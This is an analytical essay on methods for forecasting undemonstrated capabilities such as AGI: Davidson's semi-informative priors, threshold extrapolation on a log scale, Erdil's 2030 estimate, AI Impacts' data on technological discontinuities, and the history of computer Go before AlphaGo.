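A run of failures can lower a forecast much more if the forecaster allows that the goal may be impossible. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and counts each calendar year as a trial. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 64 failures raise the chance of impossibility only to 23%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the chance of impossibility rises to 67%. With Laplace's prior, it rises to 94%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 1%. So the forecaster who initially thought AGI would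 be easiest, if possible, ends up giving it the lowest chance of arriving by 2036.

A long run of failures is strong evidence against a technology that should have been easy if it was possible, but weak evidence against one that everybody expected to be hard. Similarly, a minute's fruitless search of a small drawer nearly proves that a lost key isn't there, but the same search of a crowded attic proves very little because most of the attic is still unsearched.

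Davidson's 8% was a prior as of 2021, a starting point to adjust using other evidence. It deliberately left out what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving. He calculated that the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if forecasters could already tell that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025. A forecaster in December 2026 has six more years of evidence about AI systems, which the method ignores, and should not treat 8% as a current estimate.

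### The comparison with radioactive decay

A long wait for something doesn't always make it more likely to happen soon, though people sometimes feel that it does. Radioactive decay is the standard example. An atom of carbon-14 has an even chance of decaying within the next 5,700 years or so, whether it formed yesterday or 20,000 years ago.

The expected wait for a carbon-14 atom to decay stays the same however long the atom has already survived. Physicists know the decay rate from measurements of enormous numbers of atoms, so they have no reason to revise it when one more atom survives. Laplace's forecaster does not know the rate of success, so each failure lowers the forecaster's estimate of it and lengthens the expected wait.

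Suppose a physicist has a single atom that is equally likely to be either of two kinds, one with a half-life of a second and the other with a half-life of a thousand years. At first, it has a good chance of decaying within a few seconds. If it survives for a minute, it is almost certainly the long-lived kind, and the physicist should expect to wait for centuries. The expected wait grows because the atom's survival is evidence of which kind it is, even though its decay rate stays constant.

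Davidson's framework includes decay as an extreme case, with an infinite number of virtual successes. The forecaster is then so sure of the rate that failures don't change the estimate. With a rate of 1/300 a year, the chance of success within the next 16 years stays at 5.2% however long the failures continue. Davidson rejected this for AGI because nobody should still believe in a rate of 1/300 after 10,000 years of failure. After 64 years of failure, a forecaster who starts from 1/300 and does update has not learned much, so their estimate is only slightly lower, at 4.2%.

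In both cases, the wait for success shortens only if something builds up between attempts, such as knowledge, skill or computing power, because failure itself does not bring success closer.

### Objections to the method

Research builds up in this way, so the assumption that every trial has the same chance of success is false. In 1957 AI researchers had no realistic chance of building AGI, because much of what it would require did not yet exist. Yet the simple model makes the first year the most likely year for AGI to arrive.

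Davidson replied by building models in which AGI needs several separate achievements. The yearly chance of completing all of them starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He set these models to give the same chance of AGI within the first hundred years as the simple model. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 in the simple model, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% in that model, 5.4% if AGI needed two achievements and 6.9% if it needed a hundred. When he required the achievements to come in a fixed order, the yearly chance after about fifty years was also within a factor of two of the simple model's.

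The answers are so close because the forecaster in these models does not know how many achievements are still missing, and it might be only one. A forecaster who does know can reach a very different answer. If three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years of attempts at each, even Laplace's optimistic prior would give only a 0.8% chance (0.2³) that all three would arrive by 2036. But independence is a very strong assumption. It implies that if 997 of 1,000 necessary achievements had come easily, the last three would be no easier than before. In practice, a method that solves one problem often helps with the next, as people who expect rapid progress in AI would point out.

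A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the framework useless. They doubted that a clear-cut "first trial" existed, let alone one with a sensible probability related to later trials.

A forecaster can answer the first part of this complaint by starting with the chance of success over a longer period instead of the first trial. If that chance is 25% over the first century, the first-trial probability has to be about 1/300 for yearly trials or about 1/3,600 for monthly ones. Either way, the chance of AGI by 2036 after 64 years of failure is 4.2%. The 25% is harder to justify. Davidson could support it only with loose comparisons to other technologies, and someone who thinks those comparisons are worthless has no reason to accept the result.

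The most serious limitation is that the inputs largely determine the answer. In the calendar-year model, moving the first-trial probability from 1/3,000 to 1/50 moves the chance of AGI by 2036 from 0.5% to 12%. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson, one of the report's academic reviewers, contrasts an ideal mathematical paper, which makes its assumptions clear at the start, with papers that make readers dig for them. To understand why Davidson's estimate rises from 4% to 15%, readers do have to look at assumptions about research growth, future spending and the human brain.

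Davidson acknowledged that his inputs were highly subjective and published a tool that let readers enter their own. He also argued that the formula matters much less than the inputs, and that another reasonable formula with the same inputs would change the answer by less than a factor of two. If so, the method is more useful for finding out why two forecasters disagree than for deciding which of them is right. If one says 1% and the other 10%, based on the same decades of failure, they can work backwards to what each would have said before the first attempt.

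The method is also a poor choice when better evidence is available. Davidson's example is a large settlement on Mars, which would produce clear warning signs long before it was complete. There are none now, so a forecaster can rule out a settlement in the near future without counting any failures. Davidson suggests using the method instead to estimate when the first clear signs will appear.

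## Extending a trend to a threshold whose position is unknown

Davidson's method uses the number of failed attempts, but not how much progress anyone has made. A forecaster who can measure progress may prefer to extrapolate the trend. But when nobody has seen the capability yet, nobody knows exactly what level the trend must reach.

### What an extrapolation takes for granted

Extending a trend to a capability not yet demonstrated gives a meaningful date only if the measure tracks the capability, the forecaster knows roughly where the threshold lies, the inputs behind the progress keep growing, and the trend keeps its shape.

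A measure can improve enormously while the thing people want from it barely changes. In 1858 the first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time for a short message between New York and London from more than a week to a matter of hours. But the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, and Grace (2020) calculates in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a ship would still have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. AI benchmarks have a related weakness, because developers train their systems to do well on them. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, models at first score about 0 to 5% on new tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, and models that may have trained on data in the right format soon score above 20%. Some of that rise comes from practice for the test, so it is weaker evidence of ability on unfamiliar problems.

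Some thresholds are easy to locate. Pilots who wanted to cross the Atlantic nonstop needed a range of about 1,600 miles, a distance anyone could measure on a map. There is no comparable way to find the benchmark score at which an AI could learn a job as a new employee does. Even for Patel's tax return, the *AI 2027* writer could only roughly match the task to a programming milestone.

AI progress has relied on growth in computing power, which may slow. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power used to train the leading language models grows about fivefold a year, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold. That gap can last only while developers keep taking a larger share of the world's chips or devote more of their own to training. They still have room to take a larger share, since most of the chips are elsewhere, as the title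 of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* indicates. Larger computing clusters also take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. On the current trend, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

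Finally, two curves can fit the same history and then diverge. The size of the British Royal Navy's largest warships grew for two centuries. An exponential curve fitted to that growth puts the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, about 400 years ahead of its time. A hyperbola, which rises ever faster towards infinity at a definite date, puts it only 11 to 13 years ahead. But the hyperbola reaches infinity in the late 1860s, and Grace says it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* on many measures. Ge and colleagues also dispute the assumed shape of the curve when they claim that AI time horizons follow an S-curve.

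### A threshold somewhere on a logarithmic scale

Of the four assumptions, the one that most often fails for an unseen capability is that the threshold is known. A forecaster can still make a forecast without knowing the threshold, by spreading probability over its possible positions.

In a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt considered problems that people solve only once total spending reaches some amount D. For a problem such as building an economical fusion reactor, people may not know D even to the nearest power of ten. He suggested treating people as this uncertain if, for every amount X, they would put at most a 30% chance on D lying between X and 10X.

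Someone that ignorant should think in multiples. They have no reason to find it much likelier that a solution costs between $10 million and $100 million than between $100 million and $1 billion. Cotton-Barratt therefore proposed spreading the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, from the smallest plausible difficulty, x, to the largest, y:

chance of success by the time spending reaches z = log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

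If people have already spent z without success, the threshold can't lie below z. Removing that part of the range and spreading the probability over the rest gives:

chance of success by the time spending reaches z′ = log(z′/z) ÷ log(y/z)

The chance of success is the distance about to be covered divided by the distance left, both measured in orders of magnitude (powers of ten). Suppose a project has spent $1 million without success and could plausibly need as much as $10 billion, four orders of magnitude more. Raising the total to $10 million then has a 1 in 4 chance of success. If that fails, raising it to $100 million has a 1 in 3 chance.

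Cotton-Barratt offered the even spread as an approximation for people who know very little, and gave cases where knowing more would make it inaccurate. If a task includes a routine part that costs $1,000, nobody will complete it for $100, and the total may well be only a little over $1,000. If a slow but certain method costs $100,000, a good deal of the probability should be at exactly $100,000. People can also often see that a solution is not imminent. For example, spending another $100 will not produce fusion power, whatever probability the formula gives.

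### Erdil's estimate for human-level AI

Erdil used this kind of calculation in March 2025 to estimate the chance of human-level AI by 2030. He started from the human brain, which shows that the task is possible and roughly what it requires. By common estimates, a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person's learning up to the age of 30 takes about 10²⁴ operations.

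Developers could already run systems at that speed, and their largest training runs had passed 10²⁴ operations about two years earlier. On most tasks they also had as much training data as a person sees. Erdil concluded that they lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one, and Erdil inferred from the size of the human genome that the algorithm takes up much less than 100 megabytes. The laws of thermodynamics limit how much useful computation can have taken place on Earth during evolution. Erdil put that limit at 10⁴⁵ operations, so a search of that size should be enough to find the algorithm again.

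Erdil thought developers had so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total, which left 15 to 19 orders of magnitude before the ceiling of 10⁴⁵. He expected the total to grow about a thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude, by the end of the decade. If the threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the remaining orders of magnitude, the chance of reaching it by then is between 3/19 and 3/15, or 16% to 20%. Erdil halved the 20% figure to 10% in case the model was wrong.

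He believed the true chance was significantly higher. Developers can use an algorithm that is worse than the brain's and make up for it with more training and more computation at each use. They can also spread the cost of one training run over every copy of the system, whereas every human has to learn from scratch.

In this model, a lack of success so far hardly counts against success soon. It rules out the orders of magnitude already covered, which makes each remaining one slightly more likely to contain the threshold. The chance of success by a fixed date still falls as the date approaches without success. If the first of Erdil's three orders passes without success, two of the remaining 14 to 18 fall before 2030, and the chance drops to between 11% and 14% before any halving.

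### Doubts about the range

The ceiling of 10⁴⁵ could be too high or too low. Ahuja and Schmidt collected other estimates in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Erdil had calculated the ceiling by assuming that the energy reaching the Earth is converted into computation at the highest efficiency physics allows. When Ahuja and Schmidt assumed the efficiency of a human body instead, they got 2 × 10⁴⁰. Ajeya Cotra, whose report on AI timelines they were revisiting, had estimated the computation done by all animals with nervous systems at 10⁴¹. Other critics pointed out that a developer would also have to simulate the planet on which creatures evolved. Estimates of the computation this would add range from a negligible amount to 10⁶⁰ operations, for a simulation of the Earth molecule by molecule.

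The last column below keeps Erdil's other numbers and changes only the ceiling.

| Basis for the ceiling | Operations | Chance by 2030, before halving |
|---|---|---|
| Energy reaching the Earth, used as efficiently as a human body uses it | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 21–29% |
| Computation by all animals with nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 20–27% |
| Energy reaching the Earth, used as efficiently as physics allows | 10⁴⁵ | 16–20% |
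| An allowance for the Earth having been lucky | 10⁴⁷ | 14–18% |
| Simulating the Earth molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ | 9–10% |

The highest ceiling is nearly 20 orders of magnitude above the lowest, but the chance changes only by a factor of two or three. Erdil therefore needed a ceiling, but it did not have to be accurate.

The allowance for luck addresses a doubt that Erdil himself had raised in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. Evolution may have run on a vast number of planets and produced general intelligence on very few, and only those few would have anyone to ask how hard it was. If so, evolution's computation on Earth may have been enough only through extraordinary luck, which developers could not count on having.

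Erdil's partial answer borrows from the economist Robin Hanson, who models the origin of intelligent life as a series of N improbable steps. The chance of completing all of them in a time T is proportional to T to the power N, as long as that chance is small. Erdil took N to be about ten, and the chance of success on one planet to be about 1 in 10²⁰. A search 100 times as long would then multiply the chance by 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, which would make success likely. Bad luck would therefore raise the ceiling by only about two orders of magnitude. If there were only one improbable step, it would raise the ceiling by twenty, and the chance by 2030 would be 8% or 9%.

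Erdil's growth figure matters about as much as his ceiling. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also forecast a thousandfold increase by 2030, but in the computing power used for the largest single models, whereas Erdil's calculation depends on the total that everyone has used in the search. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate for new AI chips, it increases about 200-fold between March 2025 and the end of 2030, and the chance is 12% to 15%. If it grows fivefold a year, the rate for leading training runs, it increases about 10,000-fold, and the chance is 21% to 27%.

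The even spread is the weakest part of the argument. The ceiling comes from evolution, but developers are training larger and larger neural networks, and a limit on how many operations evolution needs doesn't guarantee that training will succeed within the same limit. Someone who thinks current designs are nearly good enough should put far more than a fifth of the probability on the next three orders of magnitude, and someone who thinks they lack an essential idea should put far less. A skeptic in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* argues that a very strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, and that evolution acquired them through a very rich search. On that view, the trend Erdil extended measures the wrong quantity, because most of the operations developers use to train bigger versions of one design don't count as searching.

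Erdil's number is therefore a starting point for someone with no opinion about current designs. It is still useful for answering a forecaster who puts the chance at 0.1% merely because no system has reached human level. With an even spread and three orders of magnitude of growth, the ceiling would have to be 3,000 orders of magnitude away to give a figure that low.

### When the path may lead nowhere

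Erdil's range assumes that success is certain by its upper end. Many skeptics doubt this because they think more computing power may never produce the capability. Halving the answer accounts for this doubt only once, at the start, but the doubt should also grow as the search continues without success.

Suppose a farmer is digging a well. There is a 70% chance that water lies within ten meters, and if it does, it is equally likely to be in any one of those meters. There is a 30% chance of no water at all. Each meter of digging stands for one order of magnitude of progress.

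Of 100 farms that fit this description, seven have water in the first meter, seven in the second, and so on down to the tenth, and 30 have none. The chance of striking water in the first meter is therefore 7%. Five dry meters rule out the 35 farms with water at those depths. Of the 65 that remain, seven have water in the next meter and 35 have water somewhere below, so the chance for the next meter has risen to 10.8% while the chance of ever finding water has dropped from 70% to 54%. After nine dry meters, 37 farms remain and seven of them have water in the last meter, so both chances are 18.9%. After ten, only the 30 dry farms are left and both chances are zero.

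Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, give the general formulas. If the initial chance that the thing is there is L, the number of equally likely places is n, and i of them have turned out empty, then:

chance that it is in the next place = L ÷ (n − iL)

chance that it is in any remaining place = L(n − i) ÷ (n − iL)

For any L between 0 and 1, each failure raises the chance of success at the next place and lowers the chance of success overall. Falk and colleagues give the example of police searching a neighborhood house by house for an escaped prisoner. The police are right to become more alert at each door and less confident that the prisoner is in the neighborhood.

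People find it hard to see that as a search keeps failing, the overall chance of success falls while the chance of success at the next step rises. The researchers asked 61 students about a letter that had an 80% chance of being in one of a desk's eight drawers, and about a late bus that might have stopped running for the night. Each student judged the overall chance in one story and the next-step chance in the other, after successive failures. Only 12 had the overall chance falling and the next-step chance rising, and nobody got the numbers right. In about two-thirds of the answers, the student kept one of the two chances fixed, as did one who wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!"

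The researchers then redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, so that students could see where the other 20% had gone. A third of a new group of 54 solved this version correctly. None of them could solve the bus problem that immediately followed, although it had the same structure.

Both mistakes have equivalents in technology forecasting. An enthusiast who keeps the overall chance fixed will treat every stretch of the trend without the capability as proof that it must arrive soon. A skeptic who keeps the next-step chance fixed will miss that ruling out nearer thresholds makes the remaining ones more likely. Two forecasters can also seem to contradict each other when their claims are compatible. One might say that the capability is more likely than ever to arrive in the next few years, and the other that it is less likely than ever to arrive at all.

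### Which facts decide between the models

Davidson's model of repeated trials gives the opposite result for the near term. Suppose each order of magnitude is a trial, all trials have the same unknown chance of success, and the forecaster again gives the first one 7%. With one virtual success, Davidson's formula lowers the estimate for the next trial after every failure.

| Orders passed without success | Threshold model: chance in the next order | Threshold model: chance of ever arriving | Equal trials: chance in the next order |
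|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 70% | 7% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 54% | 5.2% |
| 9 | 18.9% | 19% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 4.1% |

The equal-trials model fits a farmer who digs a one-meter hole in a different field every day. A dry hole suggests that the district has little water near the surface, but there are still plenty of other fields where water could be. The threshold model fits a farmer who keeps deepening one well. So a forecaster should first find out whether each attempt went further than the last or started again somewhere else. Aircraft designers who added range every year fit the threshold model, while amateurs who each build a perpetual motion machine from scratch fit the equal-trials model.

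In many research projects, it is hard to tell whether an approach failed because it was bad or because the problem is hard. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone who thinks up approaches without knowing which of them could work or how hard the problem is. Wu shows that the best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. A solver who knew how hard the problem was would never benefit from going back.

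Repeated failure is stronger evidence that a problem is hard when people have tried many different approaches, because a single approach may fail only because it is unsound. Suppose each approach has an even chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A year's work on a sound approach succeeds half the time if the problem is easy and one time in twenty if it is hard, while an unsound approach never succeeds. Five failed years on a single approach raise the chance that the problem is hard from 50% to 63%. Five failed years on five different approaches, one year each, raise it to 79%.

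The threshold model also needs a reason to believe that the threshold lies below some upper limit, such as the brain for AI or a map for the Atlantic. Without an upper limit, Cotton-Barratt's natural choice is a Pareto distribution, in which every doubling of total effort has the same chance of success however many doublings have failed. MIRI's *New Paper* describes how Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen applied that distribution to the more modest question of when people will be able to tell how far away artificial general intelligence is.

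Even when the range has an upper limit, the near-term chance rises only if the forecaster did not put extra probability on the early part of the range. Suppose half of the 70% had been on the first two orders of magnitude, 17.5% on each, with the other half spread evenly over the remaining eight. If the first two pass without reaching the threshold, the chance for the next one is 6.7%, down from 17.5% for each of the first two. Someone who wrongly predicted that a particular tenfold increase in computing power would be enough should lower their near-term estimate.

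The model also assumes that nobody has passed the threshold without noticing. Searchers found the wreck of Air France Flight 447 in an area that ships had already covered. Developers may likewise have had enough computing power for some capability for years without using it in the right way.

### How often steady trends jump

The remaining worry is that progress will suddenly depart from the trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends (38 in its summary figures) and measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800, which is 100 years of progress in 5 years and puts it 95 years ahead of its trend.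 AI Impacts calls such a jump a discontinuity, which is moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it equals more. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie plainly outside it.

Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure, from 13 to 62.5 meters | over 1,000 |
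| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Weight of the largest ship, about fivefold | about 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same, after the first cable had failed | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached, about 25 miles | 227 |
| First nonstop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing, about fourfold | 351 |
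| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power for a given weight, from about 2 to 4,500 times that of TNT | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction, from about 30 to over 90 kelvin | 140 |

At least one such jump appeared in 32% of the trends, but that figure doesn't apply to technology in general because the researchers were looking for jumps. According to AI Impacts (2019), they collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. It describes the sample as heavily skewed and the results as, at best, a loose upper limit.

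Even in this sample, large robust jumps were rare. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of one in any given year, or about 0.5% over five years. The average covers some very long histories, and most of the jumps came after 1800, so the modern rate may be higher. Still, a forecaster who extends a well-established trend by a few years has little reason to expect a jump to a century ahead of it. Chess program ratings followed their trend so closely between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of it stands out.

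Some trends can be extrapolated with more confidence than others. Trends in features of individual products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities of any kind, while trends in all other measures averaged 0.7. It is much easier to produce a sudden leap in a single feature than in overall performance at a reasonable cost. Builders can make a ship exceptionally large if they are willing to lose money on it, and the *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds. The Paris Gun shot higher than anything before it but was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

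A change of slope is a more common danger than a giant leap. Grace found that the rate of progress had changed sharply at least once in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 such a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, but after 1987 it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls the link between discontinuities and changes of slope a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect more fast progress and stop extending the old line. But the forecaster should not extend the new line for too long either, since nobody built higher than the tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand years.

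The study leaves out two kinds of surprise that matter for a capability not yet demonstrated. AI Impacts doesn't count a discontinuity when a measure stands still for a hundred years and then makes up all the expected progress at once, although anyone watching in the ninety-ninth year would have thought progress had ended. It also excludes first appearances. The number of scooters of a new model goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which is an infinite jump by this measure, and a capability that nobody has demonstrated is also at zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* replies that an important invention would nearly always cause a jump in some broader measure on which people had already made progress, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That is a good reason to doubt that a first appearance will transform the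 economy overnight, but it doesn't help anyone predict when the first appearance will come.

Some of the jumps were predictable for people who followed the right trend. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it has to reach about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of any aircraft in the 1950s. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and Grace points out that someone following them could have predicted that the first rocket with enough range would break the Atlantic record by a huge margin. A forecaster who extended only the record for aircraft would have missed the 1957 jump.

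## Go and protein folding: capabilities missing until shortly before they arrived

No computer program had beaten a professional Go player in an even game on a full-sized board until October 2015, and none could reliably predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence until 2020. Many experts had thought each capability was a decade or more away. Researchers in both fields had kept careful scores for years, so anyone can see what the trends were before each capability appeared and how people interpreted them at the time.

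### Ranks and handicap stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. *Go-bot* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains why the methods that worked for chess failed in Go. A Go player can have more than 250 possible moves at each turn, compared with roughly 40 in chess. A chess program can judge a position fairly well by adding up the value of the pieces, but the value of a Go stone depends on all the other stones.

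Beginners start at about 30 kyu, and the number falls as they improve. The next rank after 1 kyu is 1 dan, and the amateur dan ranks then rise to about 7. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, and its grades are much closer together. When players of different strength meet, the weaker one usually starts with extra stones on the board, about one for each amateur grade between them.

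Handicap stones make Go unusually good for measuring progress. A program that would lose every even game against a professional might win with a head start of nine stones, and a few years later with six, so its improvement can be measured long before it can compete on equal terms. Nick Wedd, who kept a record of public matches between people and programs, put the results on one scale in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. He treated a 9-dan professional as equal to 9 dan on the amateur scale, and a handicap of n stones as worth n − ½ grades. On this scale, a program that beats a 9-dan professional with four stones plays at about 9 − 3½ = 5½ dan.

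### What people expected

In 1997, two months after the chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue, the *New York Times* published a forecast about Go, which *Notch one more for computers* quotes: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". Programmers were more hopeful. When Darren Cook asked Go enthusiasts for predictions that year, John Tromp, a researcher and decent amateur player, found their answers so optimistic that he bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match before 2011. He won the bet in December 2010 by taking four straight games. Thirteen months later he lost to a different program, Zen, by three games to one.

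In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery celebrated the hundredth anniversary of Alan Turing's birth. Some 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, were due to attend. During a panel, someone asked when computers would beat the best Go players. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, answered first, recalling a similar poll at a chess championship around 1980 in which everyone but him had been far too optimistic. The moderator then asked for a show of hands, starting at about a century and counting down by decades. When he got to less than ten years, one man raised his hand, and people laughed.

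That man was right, but the poll is weaker evidence of expert blindness than it seems. Nobody specified whether "ten years" meant within ten years or about ten years from now, so some of the fair number of people who raised their hands at ten years may have meant any date up to then. Many in the audience apparently never raised a hand. They had also just heard Thompson's story, which was a warning against optimism, and few of them worked on Go.

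Rémi Coulom wrote Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest Go programs of the time, and invented Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind nearly all its rivals. A program using this method plays out thousands of partly random games from each promising move and prefers the moves that win most often. In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat a 9-dan professional with a handicap of four stones in its favor. The journalist Alan Levinovitz asked Coulom when a program would win without a handicap. Coulom said, "I think maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. The article appeared in *Wired* that May. American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014) repeats its headline, which called Go the game that computers still can't win.

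### What the record pointed to

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The data from before programs played on public servers are poor, but the later data fit that rate. A blog post by Chris Ball, forwarded to a mailing list in *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* (Leitl, 2012), reported that Zen reached 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012 on KGS, an online server that rates its players. Grace put Zen's rate at close to one dan a year. Ball saw no reason in principle for the improvement to stop.

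In March 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, first with a five-stone handicap and then with four. That left it about 3½ stones short of an ordinary 9-dan professional. At one stone a year, it would close that gap by late 2015. Anyone at the Turing celebration could have worked this out, allowed another stone or so for the very best players and for doubt about how the rating systems compare, and predicted that it would match those players in 2016 or 2017.

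Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program Aya, extended the trend in 2011 and expected programs to overtake the best humans in about four years. A Go player in *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a 2011 forum discussion, guessed "maybe 10 years". In March 2012, most of the players who answered Ingo Althöfer in *Provocative Question* expected programs to catch up with professionals in about five to ten years. Althöfer had believed several programmers who told him that Monte Carlo tree search would soon reach its limit, but after Zen's victories he no longer knew what to expect.

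The trend then seemed to stop. The table compares each year's best-known win with a line that rises one stone a year from Takemiya's defeat, using Wedd's scale and the results on computer-go.info.

| Date | Result | Level the win suggests | Level on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Zen beats Takemiya Masaki (9-dan professional) with four stones | 5½ dan | 5½ dan |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone beats Yoshio Ishida (9-dan) with four stones | 5½ dan | 6½ dan |
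| March 2014 | Crazy Stone beats Norimoto Yoda (9-dan) with four stones | 5½ dan | 7½ dan |
| March 2015 | DolBaram beats Cho Chikun (9-dan) with four stones | 5½ dan | 8½ dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui (2-dan) with no handicap | 6⅔ dan | 9 dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol (9-dan) with no handicap | 9 dan | 9½ dan |

Part of this standstill came from how organizers arranged the games. From Takemiya's defeat until March 2015, no professional in Wedd's record gave a program fewer than four stones on the full board, so no program had a chance to win with fewer. Most of the standstill was real, though, since Cho won when he gave Crazy Stone three stones in 2015, and Zen lost four of its five games against professionals that year even with four stones. One forum user had calculated in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) that steady progress would take Zen to 7 dan at slow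 speeds by September 2012. An experimental version briefly reached that rank in January 2016.

This makes Coulom's ten-year estimate look more reasonable. Closing a gap of 3½ stones in ten years requires gaining about a third of a stone a year, and programs had made no visible gains against professionals in the previous two years. Schaeffer and colleagues also noted in July 2014 that progress had slowed. They expected programs to match the best humans "eventually" but gave no date.

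Still, a longer record would have made a forecaster hesitate to conclude that the trend had ended. Grace describes prize matches, held until 2000, in which programs played strong young players for increasingly large prizes at decreasing handicaps. The record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and did not move in another three. Progress at one stone a year had always included standstills about this long. A forecaster who assumed the old rate would resume in March 2014 would have expected a program to match a 9-dan professional in the second half of 2017.

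### How much of a jump AlphaGo was

The AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo by adding neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning. On January 27, 2016, Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced in *AlphaGo* that the program had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016, and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, by three to none in May 2017.

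Outsiders did not learn of the match with Fan for nearly four months. In November 2015 a Chinese professional won two of three games against DolBaram, one of the best public programs, while giving it a handicap of four to six stones. Anyone who judged the state of the art by that match underestimated it by three or four stones.

People at DeepMind and elsewhere said experts had thought a result like AlphaGo's was at least ten years off. Whether AlphaGo was a jump depends on which trend a forecaster had been extrapolating. It was far above the flat record of 2012 to 2015, but roughly on the trend that Zen's rise had suggested in 2012.

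Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued before the match with Lee that much of the apparent jump came from added hardware and effort. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, more than any earlier Go program. DeepMind's tests showed that hardware alone could move AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. AlphaGo also had 15 to 20 people working on it, whereas Grace had found that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs. Brundage argued that the old trend reflected small teams with small computers, and that a forecaster should have expected faster progress once a large company took an interest. He thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of that trend.

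The argument about effort is convincing, and it bears on whether anybody has seriously tried, which is one of the four questions about missing capabilities. At a meeting about a year earlier, game AI specialists generally agreed that Google or a similar company could speed up progress in computer Go with a concerted effort. Before such an effort, the lack of a champion program partly reflected how few people were working on one.

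The argument that hardware explains AlphaGo's strength is weaker. Silver and Hassabis report that AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 499 of 500 games against other programs. On the Elo scale, which converts winning odds into points, that is a gap of about 1,080 points. Grace's data show older programs gaining around 100 points from each doubling of computing power, and less as they got stronger. Closing the gap would have taken nearly eleven doublings, or well over a thousand times the hardware. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) reports a similar pattern in AlphaGo's own results, where exponential growth in hardware brought only roughly linear gains in Elo. Large computers had also failed to bring the older method up to professional strength. In 2010 the program MoGoTW ran on 512 processor cores of a supercomputer and still played a 5-dan professional with a seven-stone handicap.

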